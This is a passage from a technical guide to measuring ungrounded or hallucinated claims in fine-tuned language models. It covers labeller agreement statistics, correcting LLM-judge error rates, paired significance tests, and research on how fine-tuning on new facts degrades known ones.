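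1. Take the majority label for each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate how often each labeller gives each label when the true label is, say, "supported".
3. Use these estimates to work out the true labels again, so that reliable labellers have more influence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is $k$ is

$$P(k \mid l_1, \dots, l_n) \propto p_k \prod_{a=1}^{n} \pi^{(a)}_{k,\,l_a}$$

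where $l_a$ is the label from labeller $a$, $p_k$ is the share of items with true label $k$, and $\pi^{(a)}_{k,\,l}$ is the probability that labeller $a$ gives label $l$ when the truth is $k$.

Suppose supported and unsupported sentences are equally common. One labeller, who is right 95% of the time, marks a sentence as unsupported, and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, mark it as supported. The odds that it is unsupported are

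$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 8.4$$

to 1, or about 89%, although the majority chose the other label. Chen and colleagues used the model only to choose labellers, and then took the majority vote of three people on each item.

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that labellers make mistakes independently. If most of them misunderstand a rule in the same way, the one labeller who applies it correctly will look unreliable. The tester should therefore read some of a labeller's disputed items before removing them from the project.

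### Settling disagreements

Majority votes work well for disagreements caused by careless mistakes, but if the cause is an unclear rule, someone with authority over the guidelines has to decide. What that person is shown can affect the decision. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people settled cases where language models' labels conflicted with earlier human ones. They mostly sided with the models, especially when they saw a model's reasons and the words it had marked as hallucinated.

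This could mean that the models had found errors the first labellers missed, or that a written argument is more persuasive than a bare label, and the paper allows for both explanations. For a fair comparison, the tester should ask every labeller, human or model, for a reason and a passage from the source, and hide who or what proposed each label.

The labels for sentences or claims then have to be combined into one label for the whole answer. TRIVIA+ gives the answer the strictest label that any of its sentences received. One answer correctly dates the Battle of Gettysburg and calls it a turning point, but it is labelled unfaithful because it adds that there were over 50,000 casualties, a number the source doesn't contain.

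An answer usually fails if any sentence in it is unsupported. This rule makes sense if a single invention can do harm, but it magnifies labelling mistakes. If labellers wrongly reject 3% of supported sentences, and their mistakes are independent, a fully grounded answer of ten sentences has a 26% chance of failing. The tester should therefore recheck every sentence that causes an answer to fail.

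### Measuring agreement with kappa

Suppose two people label 100 sentences and agree on 92 of them. Each marks eight sentences as unsupported, but only four of these are the same:

| | B: unsupported | B: supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: unsupported | 4 | 4 |
| A: supported | 4 | 88 |

Agreement of 92% sounds good, but most sentences are supported, so two people would often agree even if they labelled at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance,

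$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If each person marks 8% of sentences as unsupported at random, both choose "unsupported" $0.08 \times 0.08 = 0.0064$ of the time and both choose "supported" $0.92 \times 0.92 = 0.8464$ of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.8528, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.8528}{1 - 0.8528} \approx 0.46$$

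If each person had marked 50 sentences as unsupported, with 46 in common, they would still have agreed on 92 sentences. Chance agreement would have been only 0.5, and kappa would have been 0.84.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues note that kappa understates agreement when one label dominates. Their own results show how strong the effect can be:

| Question | Fields | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
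| Is the claim worth checking? | All | 77% | 0.29 |
| Is the claim worth checking? | Arts and humanities | 76% | 0.17 |
| Is the claim factual? | All | 72% | 0.30 |
| Is the claim factual? | Arts and humanities | 73% | 0.06 |

When judging whether claims were factual, labellers agreed slightly more often in the arts and humanities than across the five fields together, but their kappa was close to zero. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement in the arts and humanities gives about 71%, the level expected if both labellers accept about 83% of the claims.

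Some researchers also report AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, if both people use the rarer one for a share $q$ of the items, chance agreement is $2q(1-q)$ for AC1 and $q^2 + (1-q)^2$ for kappa. These are equal when $q$ is one half. *CrossHallu* (2026), which compares a model's labels with a human expert's, reports 0.82 for both coefficients and concludes that the result isn't an effect of unbalanced labels. But for the 100 sentences above, AC1 is 0.91 and kappa is 0.46.

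For a test of grounding, the low kappa is the more useful warning. The two people flagged 12 sentences between them but agreed on only four, so each flagged half of the sentences the other did. Both would report that 8% of sentences are ungrounded, but after someone settles the disagreements, the figure could be anywhere from 4% to 12%, even if there were no ungrounded sentences that both people missed.

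A kappa is also hard to interpret without the share of each label. Chen and colleagues report a *Fleiss' kappa*, the version for more than two labellers, of 0.46 for items with three independent labels. If that figure refers to the two final labels for whole answers, and 35% of those answers were unfaithful, then any two labellers agreed only about 75% of the time.

### Why some datasets report much higher agreement

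Two Arabic datasets from 2026 have kappas of 0.92 or higher. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.92 for 4,000 answers about Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) collected answers from 17 models to 827 questions. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) gives kappas for those answers of between 0.94 and 0.977, depending on the model.

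These labellers had an easier task. Each question came with a verified answer, often only a few words long. There is little room for disagreement when the question is what year the schistosomiasis worm was discovered and the verified answer is 1851. They didn't have to search a long report or decide how much it implied.

The researchers had also removed many of the hard cases. Both teams dropped or rewrote ambiguous questions. Alansari and Luqman also excluded questions of opinion, questions on which reliable sources conflict, and all questions about law, because the right legal answer varies by country. A company can't leave out its own ambiguous documents if its model will have to handle them.

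Two features of *HalluTruthQA-4K* make its kappa higher or harder to compare. First, its labels are almost balanced, with about 45% of its answers containing a hallucination. Second, one expert in each field labelled the answers, and two research assistants then reviewed the experts' records. People who can see an existing label may be more likely to accept it. For *CrossHallu*, the human expert couldn't see the model's labels.

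Even under these conditions, agreement fell as the labels became more detailed. Bekhouche and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for five broad types of error and 0.80 for 22 narrower ones. A tester who only needs a hallucination rate can manage with a few labels.

### What to publish

The most useful data to publish are the individual labels from before any disagreements were settled. Readers can then calculate kappa or any other measure and see which kinds of claim the labellers disagreed on. If the labels have to stay private, the four counts from a table like the one above take up little space and are more informative than kappa alone.

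Published labels should come with the guidelines, including the decisions on borderline cases. Ding and colleagues also saved the web pages their labellers had used, so others can check the out-dependent labels even if the pages change. Chen and colleagues released their labels for sentences as well as whole answers, so others can replace the strictest-label rule with another.

The test report should give the ungrounded-claim rate twice, with and without the claims that need outside knowledge. It should also state how many claims the labellers found ambiguous and whether these count as ungrounded. In VeriGray, reporting only GPT-5's 6% would hide that another 16% of its sentences were in doubt.

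## Using a language model as judge, and correcting for its errors

Labelling claims by hand is slow and has to be redone whenever a developer changes the model being tested, so most testers use a language model to label most of the claims. This judge also makes mistakes, but testers can use a hand-labelled sample to correct the hallucination rate calculated from its labels.

### Kinds of automatic labeller

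The simplest automatic labellers count shared words. ROUGE-L scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference text, in the same order but with gaps allowed. The tester picks a threshold and treats answers below it as hallucinations. In the Leeds example, "Sales fell 12% on the year" contradicts the source but shares five of its six words with it. "Turnover grew by about an eighth" is correct but scores zero because it shares no words with the source. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so it can match synonyms, but opposites like "rose" and "fell" often have similar representations too.

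An *entailment model* comes closer to testing grounding. It estimates the probability that one text follows from another, so a tester can give it the source and a claim. A *specialised checker*, like MiniCheck, is a small model trained to check claims against a source. A *judge* is a general language model that labels answers by following written instructions. It needs no extra training, and its prompt can include all the guidelines that human labellers follow.

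*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of measure on four datasets, with 37 models. Most of the measures agreed only weakly with people and with each other. One measure of consistency did about as well as chance or worse on all six sets of human labels. On two of those sets it labelled every answer a hallucination, which looked accurate only because most of the answers were hallucinations. A checker trained on dialogue did well on similar dialogue but worse than random guessing on another dataset. GPT-4 used as a judge was the most reliable on average.

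### How the prompt changes the labels

Judges have improved since then, but their labels still depend heavily on the criterion in the prompt. Valjakka and colleagues measured this with 300 general-knowledge questions, some of which required combining several facts or invited common misconceptions. Three small models answered each question, giving 900 answers. One person labelled them all by the truth criterion, looking facts up when the reference answer wasn't enough to decide. A second person independently labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 271, a kappa of 0.81.

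Seven judges then labelled the same 900 answers. One prompt used the grounding criterion. Another used the truth criterion and stated that correct details missing from the reference were acceptable. These are the results for the 300 answers from Llama 3 8B, of which the first person had labelled 134 as hallucinations:

| Judge | Kappa, grounding prompt | False alarms / missed | Kappa, truth prompt | False alarms / missed |
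| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 110 / 1 | 0.78 | 20 / 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 27 / 16 | 0.76 | 17 / 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 | 70 / 3 | 0.76 | 15 / 21 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.54 | 58 / 13 | 0.66 | 23 / 28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.57 | 52 / 14 | 0.59 | 23 / 37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 96 / 12 | 0.48 | 42 / 35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 59 / 36 | 0.30 | 13 / 85 |

The change of criterion had the largest effect on GPT-5.4. With the grounding prompt, it flagged 297 of the 300 answers from Mistral 7B, and its kappa on those answers was 0.02. A third prompt, with more detailed rules for applying the truth criterion, was no better overall than the second.

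GPT-5.4's false alarms count as errors only when answers are judged by truth rather than grounding. Its prompt told it to flag anything the reference didn't support, and a reference like "Melbourne" supports very little. Claude Opus 4.7 had far fewer false alarms with the same prompt, but it may have applied the instruction less strictly. Nobody labelled the answers for grounding, so the study can't show which judge checks grounding better. A tester who wants to measure grounding should still use a grounding prompt, and compare the judge's labels with those of people who followed the same rules.

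The truth prompt was also longer than the grounding prompt and included a decision tree, which could have explained the improvement. To check this, Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label all 900 answers with a short and a structured version of each prompt. These are the kappas:

| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Truth | 0.71 | 0.74 |

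Changing the criterion raised kappa a lot in both versions and changed about a third of the labels. Adding structure to the truth prompt changed only 4% of the labels, and adding it to the grounding prompt lowered agreement by causing more false alarms.

Many of the false alarms came from true but unnecessary details. For example, one answer correctly named Melbourne as the city on the River Yarra, then added that it is the capital of Victoria. The researchers took 140 answers that both people had labelled as free of hallucinations and had a model delete everything except the core answer from each. With the grounding prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 53% of the original answers but only 23% of the shortened ones (excluding two failed extractions).

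The study's entailment model had the same problem more severely. At the usual threshold of 0.5, its kappa was between 0.03 and 0.05, and at least 98% of its errors were false alarms. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did better, with kappas of 0.32 to 0.49, although ROUGE-L missed many hallucinations. A full document supports far more claims than a one-word reference, so these results are weak evidence against using entailment models to check answers based on documents.

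The study is also limited to short-reference questions in English and answers from three small models, and its main labels come from one person. About 29% of the answers stopped mid-text because they reached a length limit. The judges agreed less with the human labeller on longer answers. With the truth prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the labeller on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Fine-tuning often changes answer length, so it could change a judge's error rate too.

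### Planted and natural hallucinations

A few made-up examples can't show whether a judge is reliable. All seven judges passed a check on six simple cases, but one of them, Llama 3 8B, then missed 85 of the 134 real hallucinations in the table. Large sets of planted errors can be just as misleading, even though the tester already knows the right labels.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B to detect hallucinations and compared it with a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one dataset, HaluEval, the hallucinations came from a model that had been told to write wrong answers. In RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, they arose while models were trying to answer properly. The table gives F1 scores for finding hallucinated answers:

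| Dataset | Hallucinations | Fine-tuned detector | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval | Planted | 99.6% | 82.5% |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 67.1% | 61.7% |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 66.3% | 69.4% |

The detector was almost perfect on planted hallucinations but no better than the judge on TRIVIA+. Chen and colleagues found that planted hallucinations were clearly separate from correct answers, while natural ones were mixed in with them. A detector can therefore score well on planted errors by recognising how they are written, without checking them against the source.

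On TRIVIA+, the judge found 82% of the unfaithful answers, but 40% of the answers it flagged were faithful. Both methods did worse on long sources. The judge's F1 score fell from 71% on sources under 1,000 characters to 62% on those over 5,000, and the detector's fell from 73% to 50%.

Testing a judge against labels from another model can also make it look more accurate than it is. When Chen and colleagues added three examples of past mistakes to the judge's prompt, the judge scored 93% against model-generated labels but 69% against human labels. To measure a judge's errors, a tester needs ordinary answers from the model under test, labeled by people.

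### Correcting the flagged rate

To measure the judge's errors, the tester calculates two rates from the hand-labelled sample. *Sensitivity* is the share of ungrounded claims that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of grounded claims that it passes. The sample has to include claims the judge passed as well as ones it flagged, since otherwise the tester can't tell how many ungrounded claims the judge missed.

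Let $\theta$ be the true ungrounded-claim rate, $p$ the flagged rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. The flagged claims are the ungrounded ones that the judge catches plus the grounded ones that it flags by mistake:

$$p = \theta\,Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

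Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of claims. The true rate is then

$$\frac{0.12 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.07}{0.75} \approx 9.3\%$$

Out of 1,000 claims, about 93 are ungrounded, and the judge correctly flags 74 of them. It also wrongly flags about 45 of the 907 grounded claims, so it flags roughly 120 claims in total.

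If the specificity is 0.90 instead, the true rate is only $0.02/0.70 \approx 2.9\%$. When most claims are grounded, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real errors. If the specificity were 0.85, the formula would give a negative rate, which would mean the estimate of specificity was too low or didn't apply to these claims.

The direction of the bias depends on the true rate. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 overstates rates below 20% and understates rates above it. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models in a comparison, the flagged rates still rank the models correctly, but they differ by only 75% of the true difference.

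Papers differ in which label they treat as positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses correct answers, so its "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies the correction to a failure rate, as in the example above.

### Why each model needs its own labelled sample

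Suppose the judge flags 12% of claims as ungrounded for both the starting model and the fine-tuned model. Judges tend to favour polished answers, so its specificity might be 0.90 on the starting model's loose prose and 0.95 on the fine-tuned model's neat template. If its sensitivity is 0.80 for both, the true rate of ungrounded claims is 2.9% for the starting model and 9.3% for the fine-tuned model, more than three times as high.

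Valjakka and colleagues' counts show that a judge's error rates can differ this much between real models. These figures are for GPT-5.4 with the truth prompt, and they concern whole answers:

| Model that wrote the answers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged | Hallucinated, by human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 88% | 47.0% | 44.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 91% | 37.7% | 38.0% |
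| Mistral 7B | 89% | 73% | 58.7% | 51.0% |

Correcting Mistral's flagged rate with Gemma's sensitivity and specificity would give 65.5%, which is further from the human figure than the uncorrected rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an even worse case. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the uncorrected labels from two judges put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the labels with one shared sample widened the gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero, so anyone relying on the corrected results would have confidently chosen the wrong model.

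Using a separate sample for each model removes the false assumption, but the correction is still imprecise when the judge is poor. It divides by $Se + Sp - 1$, or *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. One judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers. Even with separate samples, its corrected difference had an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, which is too wide to be useful.

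Fiedler recommends checking J for each model before sharing a sample between them. Similar values are encouraging but don't guarantee a good result. On maths questions, the differences in J could have been due to chance and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other.

The sensitivity and specificity estimated from a labelled sample also apply only to one version of the judge and one prompt. Even with the same prompt and the same Llama answers, GPT-5-mini's kappa was 0.76 in one of Valjakka and colleagues' runs and 0.81 in another. If the provider updates the judge, the tester can keep the human labels but has to run the new version on the labelled claims and recalculate both measures.

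### Carrying the uncertainty through

The corrected rate depends on three estimates (the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity), and its confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in all of them. If the claims are independent, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{Se+Sp-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}$$

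where $n$ is the number of claims the judge labelled, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of grounded and ungrounded claims in the hand-labelled sample. Lee and colleagues use a version with small adjustments for small samples.

Suppose the judge labels 2,000 claims and people label a separate random sample of 300, of which 28 are ungrounded. With the figures from the first example, the 95% interval is 9.3% plus or minus 4.1 percentage points. Ignoring the judge's errors would give 12% plus or minus 1.4 points, a much narrower interval that doesn't contain 9.3%.

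More than half of the uncertainty here comes from the specificity, so the sample needs plenty of grounded claims. Labelling 150 grounded and 150 ungrounded claims would widen the margin to 4.7 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first, then using the judge's error rates on those to decide how to divide the rest.

A *bootstrap* can allow for errors that cluster within an answer. It works by repeatedly drawing whole documents:

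1. Draw as many documents as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the flagged rate for the claims from those documents.
3. Draw new values for sensitivity and specificity that reflect how many labelled claims each estimate rests on.
4. Put the three figures into the correction formula.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

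*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to estimate how often items from different reviews of the same paper were similar. The judge, GPT-5.4, labelled 65,704 pairs. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 97%. When comparing two models, the tester should use the same documents for both in each draw, because some documents are harder for both models.

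Lee and colleagues tested their intervals on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers. They used 10% of the human votes to correct GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of six models' win rates. Over 100 random splits of the data, the intervals contained the correct win rate at least 95% of the time for every model. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

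### Combining human and judge labels

The 300 hand labels alone also give an estimate of the ungrounded-claim rate. In the example above, this estimate is 9.3% plus or minus 3.3 points, which is more precise than the corrected judge's. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they tested would have given a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that its corrected estimate was more precise than one from the labels alone.

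*Prediction-powered inference* combines the two sets of labels. It starts with the rate that people found in the sample and adjusts it if the judge flags more or fewer claims elsewhere:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{rest}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share of the sample that people labelled as ungrounded, while $p_{\text{sample}}$ and $p_{\text{rest}}$ are the shares that the judge flagged in the sample and in the other claims. In a version called PPI++, the weight $\lambda$ depends on how informative the judge is. When the judge labels many more claims than people do, the best weight is about

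$$\lambda \approx \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(Se+Sp-1)}{p(1-p)}$$

which is 0.6 in this example. If people find 9.3% of the sample ungrounded, and the judge flags 12% of the sample but 13% of the rest, the estimate is $9.3 + 0.6 \times (13-12) = 9.9\%$. If the judge is no better than guessing, $\lambda$ is 0 and only the human labels count.

For the same 300 hand-labelled claims and 2,000 judged ones, the margins of error compare as follows:

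| Method | 95% margin |
| --- | --- |
| Corrected judge | ±4.1 points |
| Human labels alone | ±3.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.6 points |

Human labels alone would need about 490 claims to match PPI++, so the judge saves roughly 190 hand labels. That saving is useful, but much smaller than one might expect from 2,000 judged claims. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also found PPI++ more precise than the correction formula for yes/no labels.

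Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the sample and the test set have different true rates, for example because the tester chose especially difficult documents for the sample. The correction formula still works in that case if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. They may differ on difficult documents, so it is safer to draw the sample at random from the test answers. With a random sample for each model, PPI++ is the better choice.

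PPI++ still needs a reasonably good judge. In Fiedler's maths comparison, where the models were almost tied, it estimated the difference at less than one point. In biology it identified the better model, but with the smaller samples it estimated that model's lead at about 14 to 15 points instead of 4.8. In such cases, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking whichever method gives the most favourable number.

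All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If labellers wrongly reject some grounded claims, the corrected rate will contain the same error, no matter how many claims the judge labels.

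## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting model

Suppose 21% of a fine-tuned model's answers contain an ungrounded claim, after correction for the judge's errors. The tester can't tell from this figure alone whether fine-tuning helped or hurt, because the starting model might have done better or worse on the same documents. The tester has to run both models and look at the inputs on which they differ.

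### Keeping everything else the same

Both models should get the same inputs, temperature, length limit and search tools. If a program enforces a schema for one, it should do so for the other. A fine-tuned model may fill in the Leeds template without instructions, but the starting model was not trained on it. A prompt that describes the five fields and allows "not stated" gives both a fair chance. The tester can also run each model with the prompt it would have in use, but the result then reflects the prompts as well as the fine-tuning.

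An answer cut off by the length limit makes fewer claims, so it has fewer chances to include an invented one. If only one of the models tends to reach the limit, its ungrounded answers will look rarer than they are.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting model shows the total effect of fine-tuning but not the cause. The content of the examples may have taught the model to invent figures, or any further training might have had the same effect. To help tell which, the developer can train a third model, called a *control*, from the same starting model with the same settings and number of examples, but with different content in the examples. If the developer suspects that the original example answers contain figures missing from their sources, the control's examples could replace those figures with "not stated". If the control then invents fewer figures than the first fine-tuned model,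 the unsupported figures in the original examples probably caused the difference.

### McNemar's test

Here is an invented result for 200 inputs, with one answer from each model to each input:

| | Starting model: no ungrounded claims | Starting model: at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned model: no ungrounded claims | 150 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned model: at least one | 22 | 20 |

The starting model failed on 28 inputs (14%) and the fine-tuned model on 42 (21%). On 170 inputs they had the same result, which says nothing about which is better. The fine-tuned model was worse on 22 of the other 30 and better on eight. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each of those 30 would have been equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. *McNemar's test* measures how surprising a split of 22 to 8 would then be. With $b$ and $c$ for the two counts, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence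 in Language Models* (2026) gives the statistic as

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(14-1)^2}{30} \approx 5.6$$

The *p-value* is about 0.02, meaning a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time by chance. Subtracting 1 makes the test slightly more conservative, and without it the statistic would be 6.5. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a report on a Yiddish language model, uses an exact version that calculates the coin-toss probability directly. For 22 and 8, the exact version gives 0.016. It is safer when the models differ on only a few inputs.

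Testing both models on the same documents makes the comparison more precise, because some documents are hard for any model. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 7 points plus or minus 5.3. If the two rates had come from separate sets of 200 documents, the interval would be 7 points plus or minus 7.4, which includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

The p-value doesn't show how large the difference is. A split of 22 to 8 would have the same p-value among 2,000 inputs, but the difference in rates would be only 0.7 points. A large difference can also be inconclusive if there are few inputs. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports that a 14.3-point gap between two models was not statistically significant under McNemar's test. A test report should therefore give the four counts, the difference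 with its interval, and the p-value.

McNemar's test needs a yes-or-no result for each input. For the ungrounded-claim rate, the tester can instead calculate the difference between the two models' rates on each input and apply a paired t-test or a bootstrap to those differences. Individual claims can't be paired because the two models make different claims. Template fields can be paired, but fields from the same document aren't independent, so 200 documents with five fields each don't provide 1,000 independent comparisons.

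Developers often compare several fine-tuned versions at once, which makes false positives more likely. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models. At the usual threshold of 0.05, at least one of the six possible comparisons was significant in 19% of the simulations. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which reduced the share to 4%. With six comparisons the threshold becomes about 0.008, so the split of 22 to 8 would no longer be significant.

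Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 comparisons were significant before correction and three afterwards. A developer who tries ten versions and reports only the best one against the starting model has still made ten comparisons.

### Learning new facts can damage old ones

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested whether teaching a model new facts makes it less reliable about facts it already knew. The model answered short questions, such as where a place is located, without a source to consult, so the study measures truth and not grounding.

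They first asked the starting model, PaLM 2-S, each question using ten prompts, each with a different set of worked examples. If the model never gave the right answer, even when they sampled answers at random, they classed the fact as unknown. If its most probable answer was right with all ten prompts, they classed the fact as highly known. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts.

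The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data (*epochs*), but they did a lot of harm after 50 epochs. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but 55.8% after 50 epochs.

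A set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, so the cause could have been a shortage of useful examples. To check, Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown facts and trained on the rest. After 50 epochs these models did better than the ones trained on the full sets, although they had fewer examples. The unknown facts were therefore harmful in themselves. A simple formula fits the test results well:

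$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Accuracy is in per cent, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned. If half the examples are unknown facts, a model should score about 40.6% when it has learned only the known half, and about 36.4% once it has learned the unknown half too.

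Two years later, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-weight models and looked for the cause (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026). They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. In the main experiment, they trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on held-out known facts.

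Accuracy on the held-back facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, there was no such fall.

### Self-distillation and freezing

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points with *self-distillation*, which uses an earlier copy of the model to restrain later training:

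1. Fine-tune the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learns the format.
2. Save a copy, called the teacher, and stop changing it.
3. Continue training on known and unknown facts, with a penalty for moving away from the teacher's next-token probabilities.

The quantity to minimise becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the teacher's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

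They also tried *freezing*, which means leaving some parameters unchanged during training. A language model alternates between attention layers, which bring together information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model at the end of training:

| What the developers trained | New facts learned | Held-back known facts |
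| --- | --- | --- |
| All parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All parameters, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All parameters, known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers preserved the old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. This could suit a developer who only wants to change tone and layout. But on two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention parameters didn't prevent forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to a single part of each attention layer. Self-distillation worked on both larger models, keeping accuracy within 2 to 3 points of the model trained only on known facts. Without it, the gap was 11 to 12 points.

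### The made-up names

There are several possible reasons why new facts damage old ones. Fine-tuning rewards an answer to every training question, so the model might learn to answer whether or not it knows the answer. It might also run out of room for facts. Or learning a new fact might disturb old facts about things the model represents similarly.

Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations by teaching the Qwen model the locations of places that don't exist. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and the others were random identifiers like "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each place to a real country and trained the model on between 1,000 and a million such facts.

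The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million realistic names, but by at most 4 points with a million random identifiers. A lack of capacity should have caused similar damage with both sets, and so should a general habit of answering, since both sets trained the model to answer every question.

In a further test with 10,000 facts, they replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with random ones. The similarity figures below come from the model before fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means that it represents the made-up names and real cities identically:

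| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation treats the model as a memory that links a vector for each name (a list of numbers) to an answer. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its score for "Milan is in Greece" changes by roughly

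$$\Delta = \eta \times a \times (k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}})$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $a$ depends only on the answers, and the last term measures how much the two names' vectors overlap. One such change is small, but thousands can add up until Greece overtakes Italy as the model's answer for Milan. The risk grows with the number of new facts and the overlap, and it is lower if Italy started far ahead. This fits another of their results. Facts that the model had known only with some prompts lost about 21 points, compared with 13 for facts it had known with all of them.

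Kaplan and colleagues describe this account as qualitative, since it predicts which conditions do more damage but not how much. It suggests that memorising company data is risky, because the names of companies, plants and products resemble other names the model has already learned.

### Higher preference scores without better facts

Most developers don't fine-tune on lists of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers. A larger model then compared its answers to 200 instructions with reference answers. The preference score is the share of these comparisons that it won, with ties counting as half:

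| Model | Preference score | Accuracy on held-back facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 38.8% | 0.820 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 0.795 |
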